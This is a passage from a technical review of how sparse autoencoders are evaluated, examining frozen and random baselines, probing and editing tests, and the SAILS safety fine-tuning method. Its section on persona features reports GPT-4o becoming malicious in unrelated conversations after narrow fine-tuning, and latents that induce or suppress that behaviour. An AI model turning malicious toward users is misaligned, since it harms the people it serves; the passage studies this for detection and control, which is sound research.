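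The soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on reconstruction, matches it on editing, and scores 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The descriptions of its latents are as abstract as those for ordinary SAEs, for example "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

The fully frozen decoder does much worse on reconstruction and editing. With JumpReLU SAEs, its explained variance is 0.58, compared with 0.85 after full training. In single BatchTopK runs at an L0 of 160 or more, it scores 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, while the trained SAE scores 0.72 to 0.74. The 0.58 also depends on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

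According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The abstract's probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and its editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one. Across all models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing.

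The editing scores are informative only on layer 12 of Gemma. On the other two layers, nearly all the SAEs score between 0.48 and 0.53, regardless of which part is frozen. One type of frozen decoder failed completely on Llama, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.50, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target attribute and always preserves the others. The scores suggest that even the trained SAEs gave little control at those layers.

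### How close a soft-frozen direction can get to a feature

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen decoder almost certainly does not contain a given feature's direction. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. For Gemma-2-2B, $n$ is 2,304, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.8 is more than 38 standard deviations from zero.

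The probability that one random direction has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the feature is at most $e^{-n\tau^2/2}$. For $\tau = 0.8$, this is about $10^{-320}$. There are 73,728 latents, so the probability that any of them starts close enough to reach the feature exactly is at most 73,728 times this, which is below $10^{-315}$.

But a soft-frozen direction can still turn up to 37 degrees towards a feature, because its cosine with its starting direction only has to stay at or above 0.8. A direction that starts perpendicular to the feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, 29 times the standard deviation for random directions. The closest of 73,728 random directions will typically start with a cosine of about 0.09, or 85 degrees from the feature. A 37-degree turn brings it to 48 degrees, a cosine of 0.67.

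Korznikov and colleagues also trained BatchTopK SAEs with tighter limits. The second column of this table gives the result of the same calculation for each limit, and the other columns give the researchers' measurements.

| Lowest allowed cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a given feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
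| 0.8 | about 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | about 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | about 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Soft-frozen directions are therefore not random in the relevant sense, so their high scores don't show that training is useless. However, the scores show that an SAE can pass the editing test with cosines far below the 0.969 that the published SAILS bound requires. Sixteen directions with cosines of 0.67 and independent errors would have a subspace recovery error of 4.2, worse than that of a single mean-difference vector.

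The editing test probably tolerates this because its mask can replace many latents at once. If 50 directions each point slightly towards the feature for "country" and their errors are unrelated, the errors largely cancel when all 50 are edited together. An adapter built from 16 directions can average out much less of the error.

The limit of 0.8 is based on the training of a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, but most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, their cosines with the starting directions were still around 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random weights account for most of the reconstruction quality. Good reconstruction early in training therefore doesn't show that the directions have settled, and they could still move towards features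 later.

### Selecting from a random dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that an SAE with random directions can reconstruct activations because its encoder learns to select useful combinations from a very large random dictionary. They don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

A rough calculation supports it for the uniformly random frozen decoder. Suppose that, for each activation, the encoder simply selects the 160 decoder directions with the highest cosines, $c_1, \dots, c_{160}$. Apart from their small components along the activation, these directions are almost perpendicular to one another. The best combination of them then captures a share of the activation's squared length equal to

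$$\frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_{160}^2$$

With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the squares of the selected cosines average about 0.0043, so $S$ is about 0.69 and the captured share is 41%. The measured explained variance on layer 12 of Gemma was 43% for BatchTopK and 46% for JumpReLU. For Llama, with 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 30%, and the measured values were 27% and 29%.

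The calculation uses no information about language or the model, so the explained variance of about 0.4 on Gemma comes from the size of the dictionary alone. The trained SAE scores far higher, at 0.85, so its directions reflect something about the activations. The synthetic tests showed why those directions may still not match the true features.

A large dictionary also helps with probing, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept such as "sports news" by chance, even if none represents it. But a learned encoder can still have a clear advantage over a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used the sets of active latents to find matching items, including in formal mathematics. A trained SAE did significantly better than a random encoder with the same number of latents and similar sparsity in 16 of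 17 comparisons. Some of this advantage may not come from learned concepts, because the random encoder's activity was less evenly distributed, with 11% of its latents never active on the calibration data. The comparison also doesn't test decoder directions, because it randomized the encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also used five-latent probing to test whether groups of latents represent a concept together, even if no single direction matches it. The best frozen baseline scored 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAE, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. But probing uses only the latents' activity, so it can't measure what their decoder directions span.

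Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the difference on each test separately. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a similar control, matching latents from trained SAEs to latents in SAEs with frozen random decoders to see how often a match passes its test by accident. (SAILS has no comparable run with random directions.)

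### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin tested more directly which scores depend on decoder directions. He took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and shuffled its decoder so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, leaving the encoder unchanged. He also made an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold to give nearly the same L0 as the original.

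| SAE | Probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder directions gives almost every latent the wrong one, but it doesn't affect probing or automated interpretability because neither test uses the decoder. A latent with an excellent description can therefore have any decoder direction. This is a problem for SAILS, which uses such descriptions as evidence even though its adapter starts from the decoder directions.

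The drop in the editing score is more favorable to Gemma Scope, and so to SAILS, because it shows that the original decoder directions carry information that arbitrary ones don't. But the soft-frozen results suggest that the test detects completely wrong directions much better than moderately inaccurate ones.

The SAE with random weights also scores well above guessing on probing and interpretability. Without this comparison, someone might take a probing accuracy of 0.74 as evidence that an SAE had learned a few meaningful concepts.

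### Which scores track known features

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs, covering five types and seven values of L0, on SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known. He checked whether SAEs with higher test scores also had a higher MCC. He could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model.

Sparse probing scores tracked MCC fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 using one latent and 0.76 using four on tasks that involved detecting a single common feature. Probing doesn't use the decoder, but among SAEs trained normally, those with better encoders evidently tend to have better decoder directions too. The shuffled SAE shows that this relationship doesn't always hold.

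Probing also stopped distinguishing between SAEs while their directions were still far from accurate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected common features with over 99% accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other tests in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, had more serious problems. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. At the usual setting of ten latents, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, then removes latents to undo the confusion. At ten latents, an SAE with perfect directions and activations scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At 500 latents, SCR scores had a correlation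 of −0.64 with MCC, so SAEs with better directions tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. Chanin recommends against using either test.

Noise makes small differences hard to interpret. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For single-latent probing, two SAEs had to differ by at least 0.035 for one run of each to reliably show which was better. In Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK results, the average difference between the trained SAE and the best frozen decoder was 0.029, which is below that threshold. Automated interpretability scores based on 200 latents had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 could also be noise. Close results like these are weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

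### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared normal models with several versions that had learned little or nothing. One was the model before training. In another, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In a third, they kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, and randomised the rest.

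Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then judged whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the latent. The scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so the same token had no consistent representation. Descriptions then predicted activity little better than chance, which means the similarity wasn't caused by a judge that accepts any description.

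Random models can still produce describable latents because language itself has sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Vs$, where the columns of $V$ are directions for different tokens and $s$ says which are present. Multiplying by a random matrix $R$ gives

$$Rx = (RV)\,s$$

The columns of $RV$ are new directions for the same tokens. An SAE could recover these directions accurately and have a latent for the word "sorry", even though the model has learned nothing about apologies or refusals. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make data look sparser than it is. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

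This problem differs from poor decoder alignment because the SAE's directions may closely match real structure in the activations. But that structure comes from the input, whereas a safety claim usually needs structure the model learned to use.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which would be expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts, while in random models latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Agreement between seeds may also distinguish trained models from random ones, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that nearly all stable latents disappeared when they randomised GPT-2.

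The result doesn't apply to every setting. Heap and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found clear differences between trained and random models when they studied one-layer transformers and models of board games. They also leave open whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that average interpretability scores are not enough to show that they do.

### Testing latents for false discoveries

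Among thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that have no real association with the label.

The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each latent's activity. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real latents do, but they contain no extra information about the label. Enkhbayar then trained one classifier on the real latents and the knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff, the test statistic is

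$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a latent with no association, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects latents with $W_j$ above a threshold $t$, choosing the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \leq -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \geq t} \leq 0.1$$

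Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test covered the 512 latents with the highest average activity and selected 129 of them. At a false discovery rate of 10%, about 13 of these could be false.

The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. A latent for film titles could represent its concept perfectly and still fail because it has nothing to do with sentiment. A latent for praise could also fail if another latent carried the same information, because the test measures what each one adds to the rest. Missing a statistical threshold is also not evidence of no association.

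The false discovery guarantee is also approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a normal distribution. SAE latents are usually zero on most inputs and, in standard designs, never negative. Enkhbayar also chose the most active latents for the test, so a rare latent for a particular kind of harmful request would probably never be included. Seven of the ten highest-ranked latents were active on more than half of the inputs, which is unusual for a specific concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) similarly found that ranking latents by how often they are active selects ones that are always on.

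Knockoffs could still improve SAILS's selection step, which doesn't control false discoveries. They would reduce the number of selected latents whose association with the safe and unsafe classes is due to chance. They wouldn't remove latents that track length or tone if these really differ between the classes, and they wouldn't reduce $\nu$. The test uses only the latents' activity and the labels, so it would have selected the same 129 latents with a shuffled decoder.

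## Supervised directions and interventions as a check

Researchers can test an SAE's decoder directions on real models in two ways. They can compare the SAE with directions calculated from labelled examples, or they can change activations along a decoder direction and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Directions from labelled examples

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The answer depends on three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. Those researchers identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) that carry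 these attributes.

For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues calculated one vector. If $a$ is the activation, the vector for sentences in which Mary is the right answer is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \text{E}[a]$$

where E stands for the average, here over 20,000 sentences. The overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute, approximates the activation for any sentence. With enough data, an attribute that no linear classifier can detect gets a vector of zero, so the method doesn't produce a direction where there is none.

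These vectors are mean differences, like the refusal directions of Joad and colleagues, so their accuracy depends on the data. Suppose we compare sentences with and without a feature whose direction is $w_1$, and the fraction of sentences containing an unrelated feature of equal strength, with perpendicular direction $w_2$, is higher by $\delta$ in the first group. The mean difference is then $w_1 + \delta w_2$, and its cosine with the right direction is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. At $\delta = 0.5$ this is 0.89, and it falls below the 0.969 that the published SAILS bound requires once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.25. Refusals and harmful completions differ in many ways, so a mean difference between them may be too inaccurate to check whether a decoder direction meets that requirement. The name task avoids this problem because its attributes vary independently.

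The weights of a probe, a classifier trained to detect a concept, are a worse reference even with perfect data. If two features have unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ with a cosine of 0.5, a probe for the first must not respond to the second, so its weights point along $w_1 - 0.5\,w_2$. That vector is 30 degrees from $w_1$, and adding it to an activation would remove some of the second feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes detected synthetic features better than their SAEs did, but better detection doesn't make the probes' weights better estimates of the features' directions.

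### How autoencoders compare on the name task

The comparison covered approximation, control and interpretability. For approximation, Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of the relevant heads with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. They also kept only what the reconstruction had missed, to see whether the preference disappeared. ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not.

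The control test changes one attribute and leaves the others unchanged. With the supervised vectors, changing the answer from Mary to Alice means subtracting $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adding $u_{\text{Alice}}$. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the real activation from the changed sentence. For an SAE, a search finds which latents to remove and add to bring the activation closest to the real one. The main comparison allows two changes, usually removing one latent and adding another.

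Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because a high success rate alone wouldn't show that an SAE had separated the attributes. The task has about 93,000 combinations of names and order, and an SAE with one latent per combination could make any edit by replacing the whole activation.

By both measures, ReLU SAEs were much worse than the supervised vectors. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, were competitive with the supervised vectors, and so were TopK SAEs. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse than the same kind of SAE with a trained decoder. This result is better evidence for trained directions than the editing scores in the previous section, where a partly random decoder did as well as a trained one.

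But the competitive SAEs had advantages that a ready-made SAE lacks. They were trained only on data from the task, and the TopK version used three active latents, one for each attribute. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse still, and needed edits to many latents to have a noticeable effect. SAILS also uses SAEs trained on general text, though much larger ones.

A second experiment used TopK SAEs trained on the same general text as their model, a 33-million-parameter network that writes children's stories. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport. When Makelov and colleagues inserted the real activation for a different animal, the model ranked that animal first among six in 77.1% of cases. With the supervised edit, it did so in 73% of cases, and the edit barely affected the sport. Changing two, four, six or eight SAE latents did not match the supervised edit.

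The interpretability results were more favourable. Many latents detected a name or a position with an F1 above 0.8, and the SAEs trained on web text had latents similar to those in the SAEs trained on the task. The kinds of latents in each head also matched what earlier research had found that head does. So the web-text SAEs detected the right concepts but gave little control over them, at least when only a few latents were changed.

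### What the autoencoders miss

In one head, the activation carries both the name that should come next and the repeated name, and removing either changes the model's preference by about the same amount. Yet across a wide range of SAE sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the names that should come next, but for at most 10% of the repeated names.

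Rarity can't explain this, because every sentence has one name in each role. The supervised vectors for the repeated name are slightly shorter, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that the longer vectors kept the SAEs from learning them. When they subtracted part of the longer vectors from the activations and retrained, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A safety feature that is common in the training data and important to the model could therefore still lack a latent if stronger features occur alongside it.

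The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names, often splitting this two-valued attribute among ten or more latents. Each of these latents was active on a small set of sentences and had no clear meaning. SAILS's proof, by contrast, assigns one latent to each safety feature.

Makelov and colleagues advise against summarising all this with the cosine between each supervised vector and the closest decoder direction, because a useful dictionary can have low cosines. Suppose an SAE represents a name as a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the particular name. If the two are perpendicular and the first is three times as long, the correction has a cosine of 0.32 with the supervised vector for the name. The two latents together still represent the name exactly, and editing both changes it.

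The SAEs in the experiment seemed to use overlapping groups of names instead. One latent was active for 23 names, most of them beginning with E or A, including Elijah, Emily and Andrew. A latent like this need not point towards any one name, although the sum of several can. This matters less for a method that uses the span of several latents' directions, provided it selects all the relevant latents. The overlapping groups also show a limit of using supervised directions as a standard, since these reflect the attributes researchers chose to label, and the model may divide the same information differently.

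### Steering with persona latents

The most prominent safety result for individual latents comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect medical advice, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. (They are a different group from the developers of SAILS, and "misalignment" here refers to a model's behaviour, not to decoder directions.)

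They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. The search for relevant latents then had three steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-4o on nine sets of obviously incorrect answers, and measure how much each latent's average activation rises on 44 test prompts. Keep 1,000 latents on the basis of this increase.
2. Add a multiple of each latent's decoder direction to every token's activation in the original GPT-4o, and measure how often its answers become malicious.
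3. Adjust the multiple for the most effective latents so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten that control the behaviour most strongly.

All ten latents made the original model malicious when added, and subtracting them suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The strongest latent was active on text associated with a toxic persona and in every misaligned model the researchers examined. They could sometimes detect misalignment from its activity before it appeared in sampled answers, and they propose using such latents as an early warning.

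These results are good evidence that the SAE found something GPT-4o uses. The SAE's training data didn't include the malicious answers, so it couldn't simply have learned a direction that separated the fine-tuned models from the original. The effect also held in both directions and appeared in several models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way test to smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

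The safety claims in the OpenAI report depend less on accurate decoder directions than SAILS's guarantee does. An early warning uses only the latent's activity, so it could work even if the latent's decoder direction were wrong. Steering requires a direction that changes the behaviour without making the model incoherent, and the experiment tested for this. The claim that a "toxic persona" feature controls the behaviour also depends on what the direction represents. To investigate this, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues examined the texts that activate each latent most strongly and the vocabulary words closest to its decoder direction. These checks can show that the direction is related to toxicity, but they don't determine its cosine similarity with a feature's direction.

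### What a successful intervention shows

A steering experiment reveals little about that cosine. Suppose the behaviour depends only on a feature with direction $w$, and the decoder direction is $d = \cos\theta\, w + \sin\theta\, u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $w$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation moves it by $\alpha\cos\theta$ along $w$. A direction with a cosine of 0.7 therefore gives 70% of the intended push, and increasing $\alpha$ by 43% makes up the difference.

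| Cosine with the feature | Strength needed for the same push along the feature | Unintended push at that strength | Share of the feature left after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.969 | 1.03 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.48 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 51% |

Both persona studies choose the steering strength by its effect, within the limit on incoherence, so a direction that matches the feature poorly can still do well. The mismatched part of the direction might make the model incoherent at a lower strength, but it might also change something that the 44 prompts don't measure.

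Selecting latents by their steering effect can favour mixtures of features over single features. Suppose two features, one for hostility and one for contempt for rules, have perpendicular unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ and contribute equally to malicious answers. At the same strength, the mixture $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ has about 1.41 times the effect of either feature alone, although its cosine with each is only 0.71. A ranking by steering effect would put the mixture first. The mixture would be the better steering vector, but the ranking doesn't help to identify the model's features.

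Removing a direction is a stricter test, because there is no strength to adjust. If we subtract the component of the activation along $d$, a share $1-\cos^2\theta$ of the feature remains, as shown in the last column. If the behaviour survives the removal, $d$ may be a poor match for the feature, although the behaviour may also depend on other features. The behaviour disappearing is weaker evidence of a good match, because removing half of the feature may be enough to stop it.

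In SAILS's own steering test on harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, raising the 50 latents to 2.5 times their normal activations lowered toxicity from 0.42 to 0.28, while reducing the activations below normal raised it. These opposite effects are harder to explain as general damage to the model than a fall alone would be.

However, multiplying activations changes all 50 latents together. On each token, the intervention adds a single vector,

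$$(\gamma - 1)\sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $\gamma$ is the multiplier and the sum covers the selected latents. If a few of them produce the whole effect, the rest could have any direction. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with 50 random latents, and they report no measure of coherence. The toxicity score comes from Perspective API, an automated classifier, and a confused reply can have low toxicity without being a refusal.

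The result is even harder to interpret because SAILS ranks latents by absolute difference, so the top ones can include some that are more active in harmful completions. Amplifying those should make the output worse. The net effect suggests that latents linked to safe responses outweighed the others, but it doesn't show which ones did or whether their directions were accurate.

### Latents that detect and latents that act

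A latent's encoder vector is used to detect a feature, while its decoder direction determines the latent's effect. The two can differ even in a good SAE. Like the probe in the earlier example, the encoder vector may need to point away from its own feature's direction to avoid responding to an overlapping feature.

The effect of adding a direction $d$ to the activation also depends on the rest of the model. If $g$ is the gradient of some behaviour measure with respect to the activation, adding $\alpha d$ changes that measure by roughly $\alpha\, g\cdot d$ for small $\alpha$. A latent can therefore detect harmful requests perfectly even though adding its direction has almost no effect on refusals, because $g\cdot d$ can be zero. For instance, a latent for chemical terms might be active on many dangerous requests, but amplifying it might only make the model write more about chemistry.

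Amplifying a latent can even have the opposite effect to the one its description suggests. In the name task, one of the heads that usually help to copy the right name contains information about "Mary" that reduces its attention to the word "Mary". Amplifying a latent that detected "Mary" there could make the head less likely to copy that name.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether latents that are good detectors also control the model's answer. In the heads that write the answer, they replaced the values of some latents with values from another sentence and checked whether the model switched to that sentence's name. Replacing all latents with an F1 above 0.6 worked well, but replacing only those above 0.7 or 0.8 worked much less often. However, when they kept the latents above 0.8 and replaced all the others, the model still gave the original name.

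The persona experiment also shows that the latents whose activity rises most don't necessarily have the strongest effect. The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect on malicious answers but ranked tenth by increase in activation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found it because they kept many candidates and then tested them by steering. SAILS goes straight from differences in activity to decoder directions. Testing each candidate's effect first would remove latents that merely detect something associated with harm, although it could still favour mixtures.

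### A certificate for the whole reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a mathematical certificate of an SAE's faithfulness. By faithfulness they mean that the model can still predict text from the SAE's reconstructions. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. This modified model, the proxy, may use only latents that appeared in a separate calibration set. Their main theorem then bounds the original model's expected loss:

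$$R \leq \hat R_{\text{proxy}} + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \text{sampling error}$$

Here $R$ is the original model's expected loss per token on new text, in bits, and $\hat R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's average loss on a held-out sample. $\hat\epsilon$ is the average change in loss caused by reconstruction, measured without restricting it to calibrated latents. $\hat\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration set, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. For a sample of $N$ sequences, the sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.

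In their experiments, the bound holds with 95% probability if the sequences are independent draws from the same distribution and the model, the SAE and the set of permitted latents are fixed before the evaluation. The loss must also be bounded, so they average the model's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

The certificate counts as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table uses a stricter version of the bound that allows for every possible set of latents of the same size. The loss increase is $\hat\epsilon$ in the formula, and agreement is how often the model's most likely next token stays the same after reconstruction.

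| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss increase (bits) | Agreement on next token | Sequences until informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | never |
| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | never |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | never |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | never |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 150,000 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 10,000 |

The early layers would probably do better with more active latents, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 per token and this SAE normally uses 192. Depth also mattered much less on GPT-2 small, so the pattern may not apply to the SAEs that SAILS uses.

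A certificate can be informative even when the SAE reconstructs activations poorly. The bound counts reconstruction error twice, in the proxy's loss and in $\hat\epsilon$. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits, so if we ignore sampling error and missing latents, the certificate is informative whenever $5.29 + 2\hat\epsilon$ is below 16.97. This allows the loss to increase by up to 5.8 bits, at which point the proxy gives the correct token about 57 times less probability on average. We can also get a tighter bound on the original model's loss without an SAE. For the same 10,000 sequences at layer 30, the direct bound is 5.50 bits, while the main theorem's bound through the SAE is 7.92.

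The certificate doesn't test individual directions, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal exclude the meaning and causal role of single latents from its scope. It can't test them because, in cases of absorption such as the dogs and labradors example, the absorbed directions reconstruct activations as well as the correct ones. The proxy's loss is therefore the same for both sets of directions, and so is the main bound if the calibration set includes all the latents.

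In another test, they assigned each latent's activation to a different latent's decoder direction, which greatly increased the loss. So the learned pairing of activations and directions matters, but they point out that a dictionary with no interpretable latents could show the same sensitivity.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of text in the sample, which consisted of 32-token sequences of ordinary English web text. The certificate stopped being informative on sequences of random tokens. A certificate for harmful conversations would need a sample of such conversations. Even then, it would bound only the average loss over them, and a rare feature that the SAE missed could have almost no effect on that average.

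## What fine-tuning loses when the directions are wrong

An inaccurate decoder direction does more damage in some fine-tuning methods than in others, because they use SAEs differently. SAILS uses decoder directions only as a starting point, and training can move away from them. Other methods delete a direction from the model's activations, and training can't correct that direction if it matches the feature poorly. Still others penalise changes in chosen latents. These penalties depend mostly on the encoder, so they can work even when the decoder directions are poor, but they leave many changes unpenalised.

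### A starting point that training moves

The SAILS theorem is about the subspace that the decoder directions span before training. Wang and colleagues then train $B$ freely and measure how far it moves on each model. They don't define the angles they report, but the accompanying distances are consistent with an average over the 16 angles between the starting and final subspaces. The last two columns of this table convert each reported angle into a subspace recovery error, as if all 16 angles were equal.

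| Model | Angle | Angle with penalty | Error between start and finish | Same, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.8° | 10.2° | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.7° | 13.4° | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2° | 11.0° | 3.9 | 1.1 |

Without the penalty, the trained subspace is about as far from its start as a single mean-difference vector is from a 16-dimensional safety subspace (3.87), so the guarantee can't carry over to the trained model. If the starting subspace on Gemma-2-2B was within 1 of the safety subspace, then by the triangle inequality the trained one is at least 2.7 away, and the adapter reached its 96.8% safety rate while moving largely out of the safety subspace. If the starting subspace was inaccurate, the theorem gave no useful guarantee to begin with.

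The drift doesn't show that training was correcting errors. The columns of $B$ start only 0.1 long, so a perpendicular change of 0.09 turns one by 41 degrees. Randomly initialized columns of the same length would drift too, and without comparing the two we can't tell how much of the drift was useful.

The optional penalty on leaving the starting subspace lowered the safety rate on Gemma-2-2B by only 1.6 points, or 8 responses if the test had 500. This suggests that the starting subspace is good enough to provide most of the benefit. Adding the penalty to LoRA without the SAILS start raised the safety rate from 87.6% to 90.4%.

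The drift figures with the penalty may be estimates rather than measurements. All three angles and all three published distances are a quarter of the corresponding figures without the penalty, to the last printed digit. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce such an exact ratio each time.

Wrong directions hurt SAILS more as an explanation than as a training method. Suppose a column of $B$ started exactly along a feature for refusal. After a turn of 41 degrees, its cosine with that feature would be 0.76, and after 54 degrees it would be 0.59. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the drift limits how strictly anyone can interpret the final directions. The columns are also PCA axes that each mix thousands of decoder directions, so they had no simple names even before the drift.

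### Removing a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning (*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) removes directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, to keep the model from relying on those concepts as it learns the task. The directions can come from an SAE or from PCA.

As the section on interventions showed, removing a direction that has a cosine of $c$ with a feature leaves a share $1-c^2$ of the feature along its own axis, which is 19% at a cosine of 0.9. During fine-tuning, this figure understates how much of the feature the model can still use. If the feature has unit direction $w$ and strength $x$, deleting the unit direction $d$ leaves $x(w - c\,d)$, which has a length of $x\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 44% of the original at a cosine of 0.9. Because this remainder always points in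 the same direction and is proportional to $x$, later layers can learn to read the feature from it and amplify it 2.3 times to restore its original strength. Noise and other features make this harder, but even a cosine of 0.99 leaves a signal at 14% of its original strength.

| Cosine with the feature | Left along the feature's axis | Length of the remainder | Left along the axis after removing ten such directions |
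|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 2.3% |
| 0.969 | 6% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that ten decoder directions all have the same cosine with the feature, and that their errors are perpendicular to the feature and to each other. Deleting the span of $k$ such directions leaves a share

$$\frac{1-c^2}{1-c^2+kc^2}$$

along the feature's axis. Ten mediocre directions can thus remove a feature better than one good direction, but they also remove nine dimensions of the activation that have nothing to do with it.

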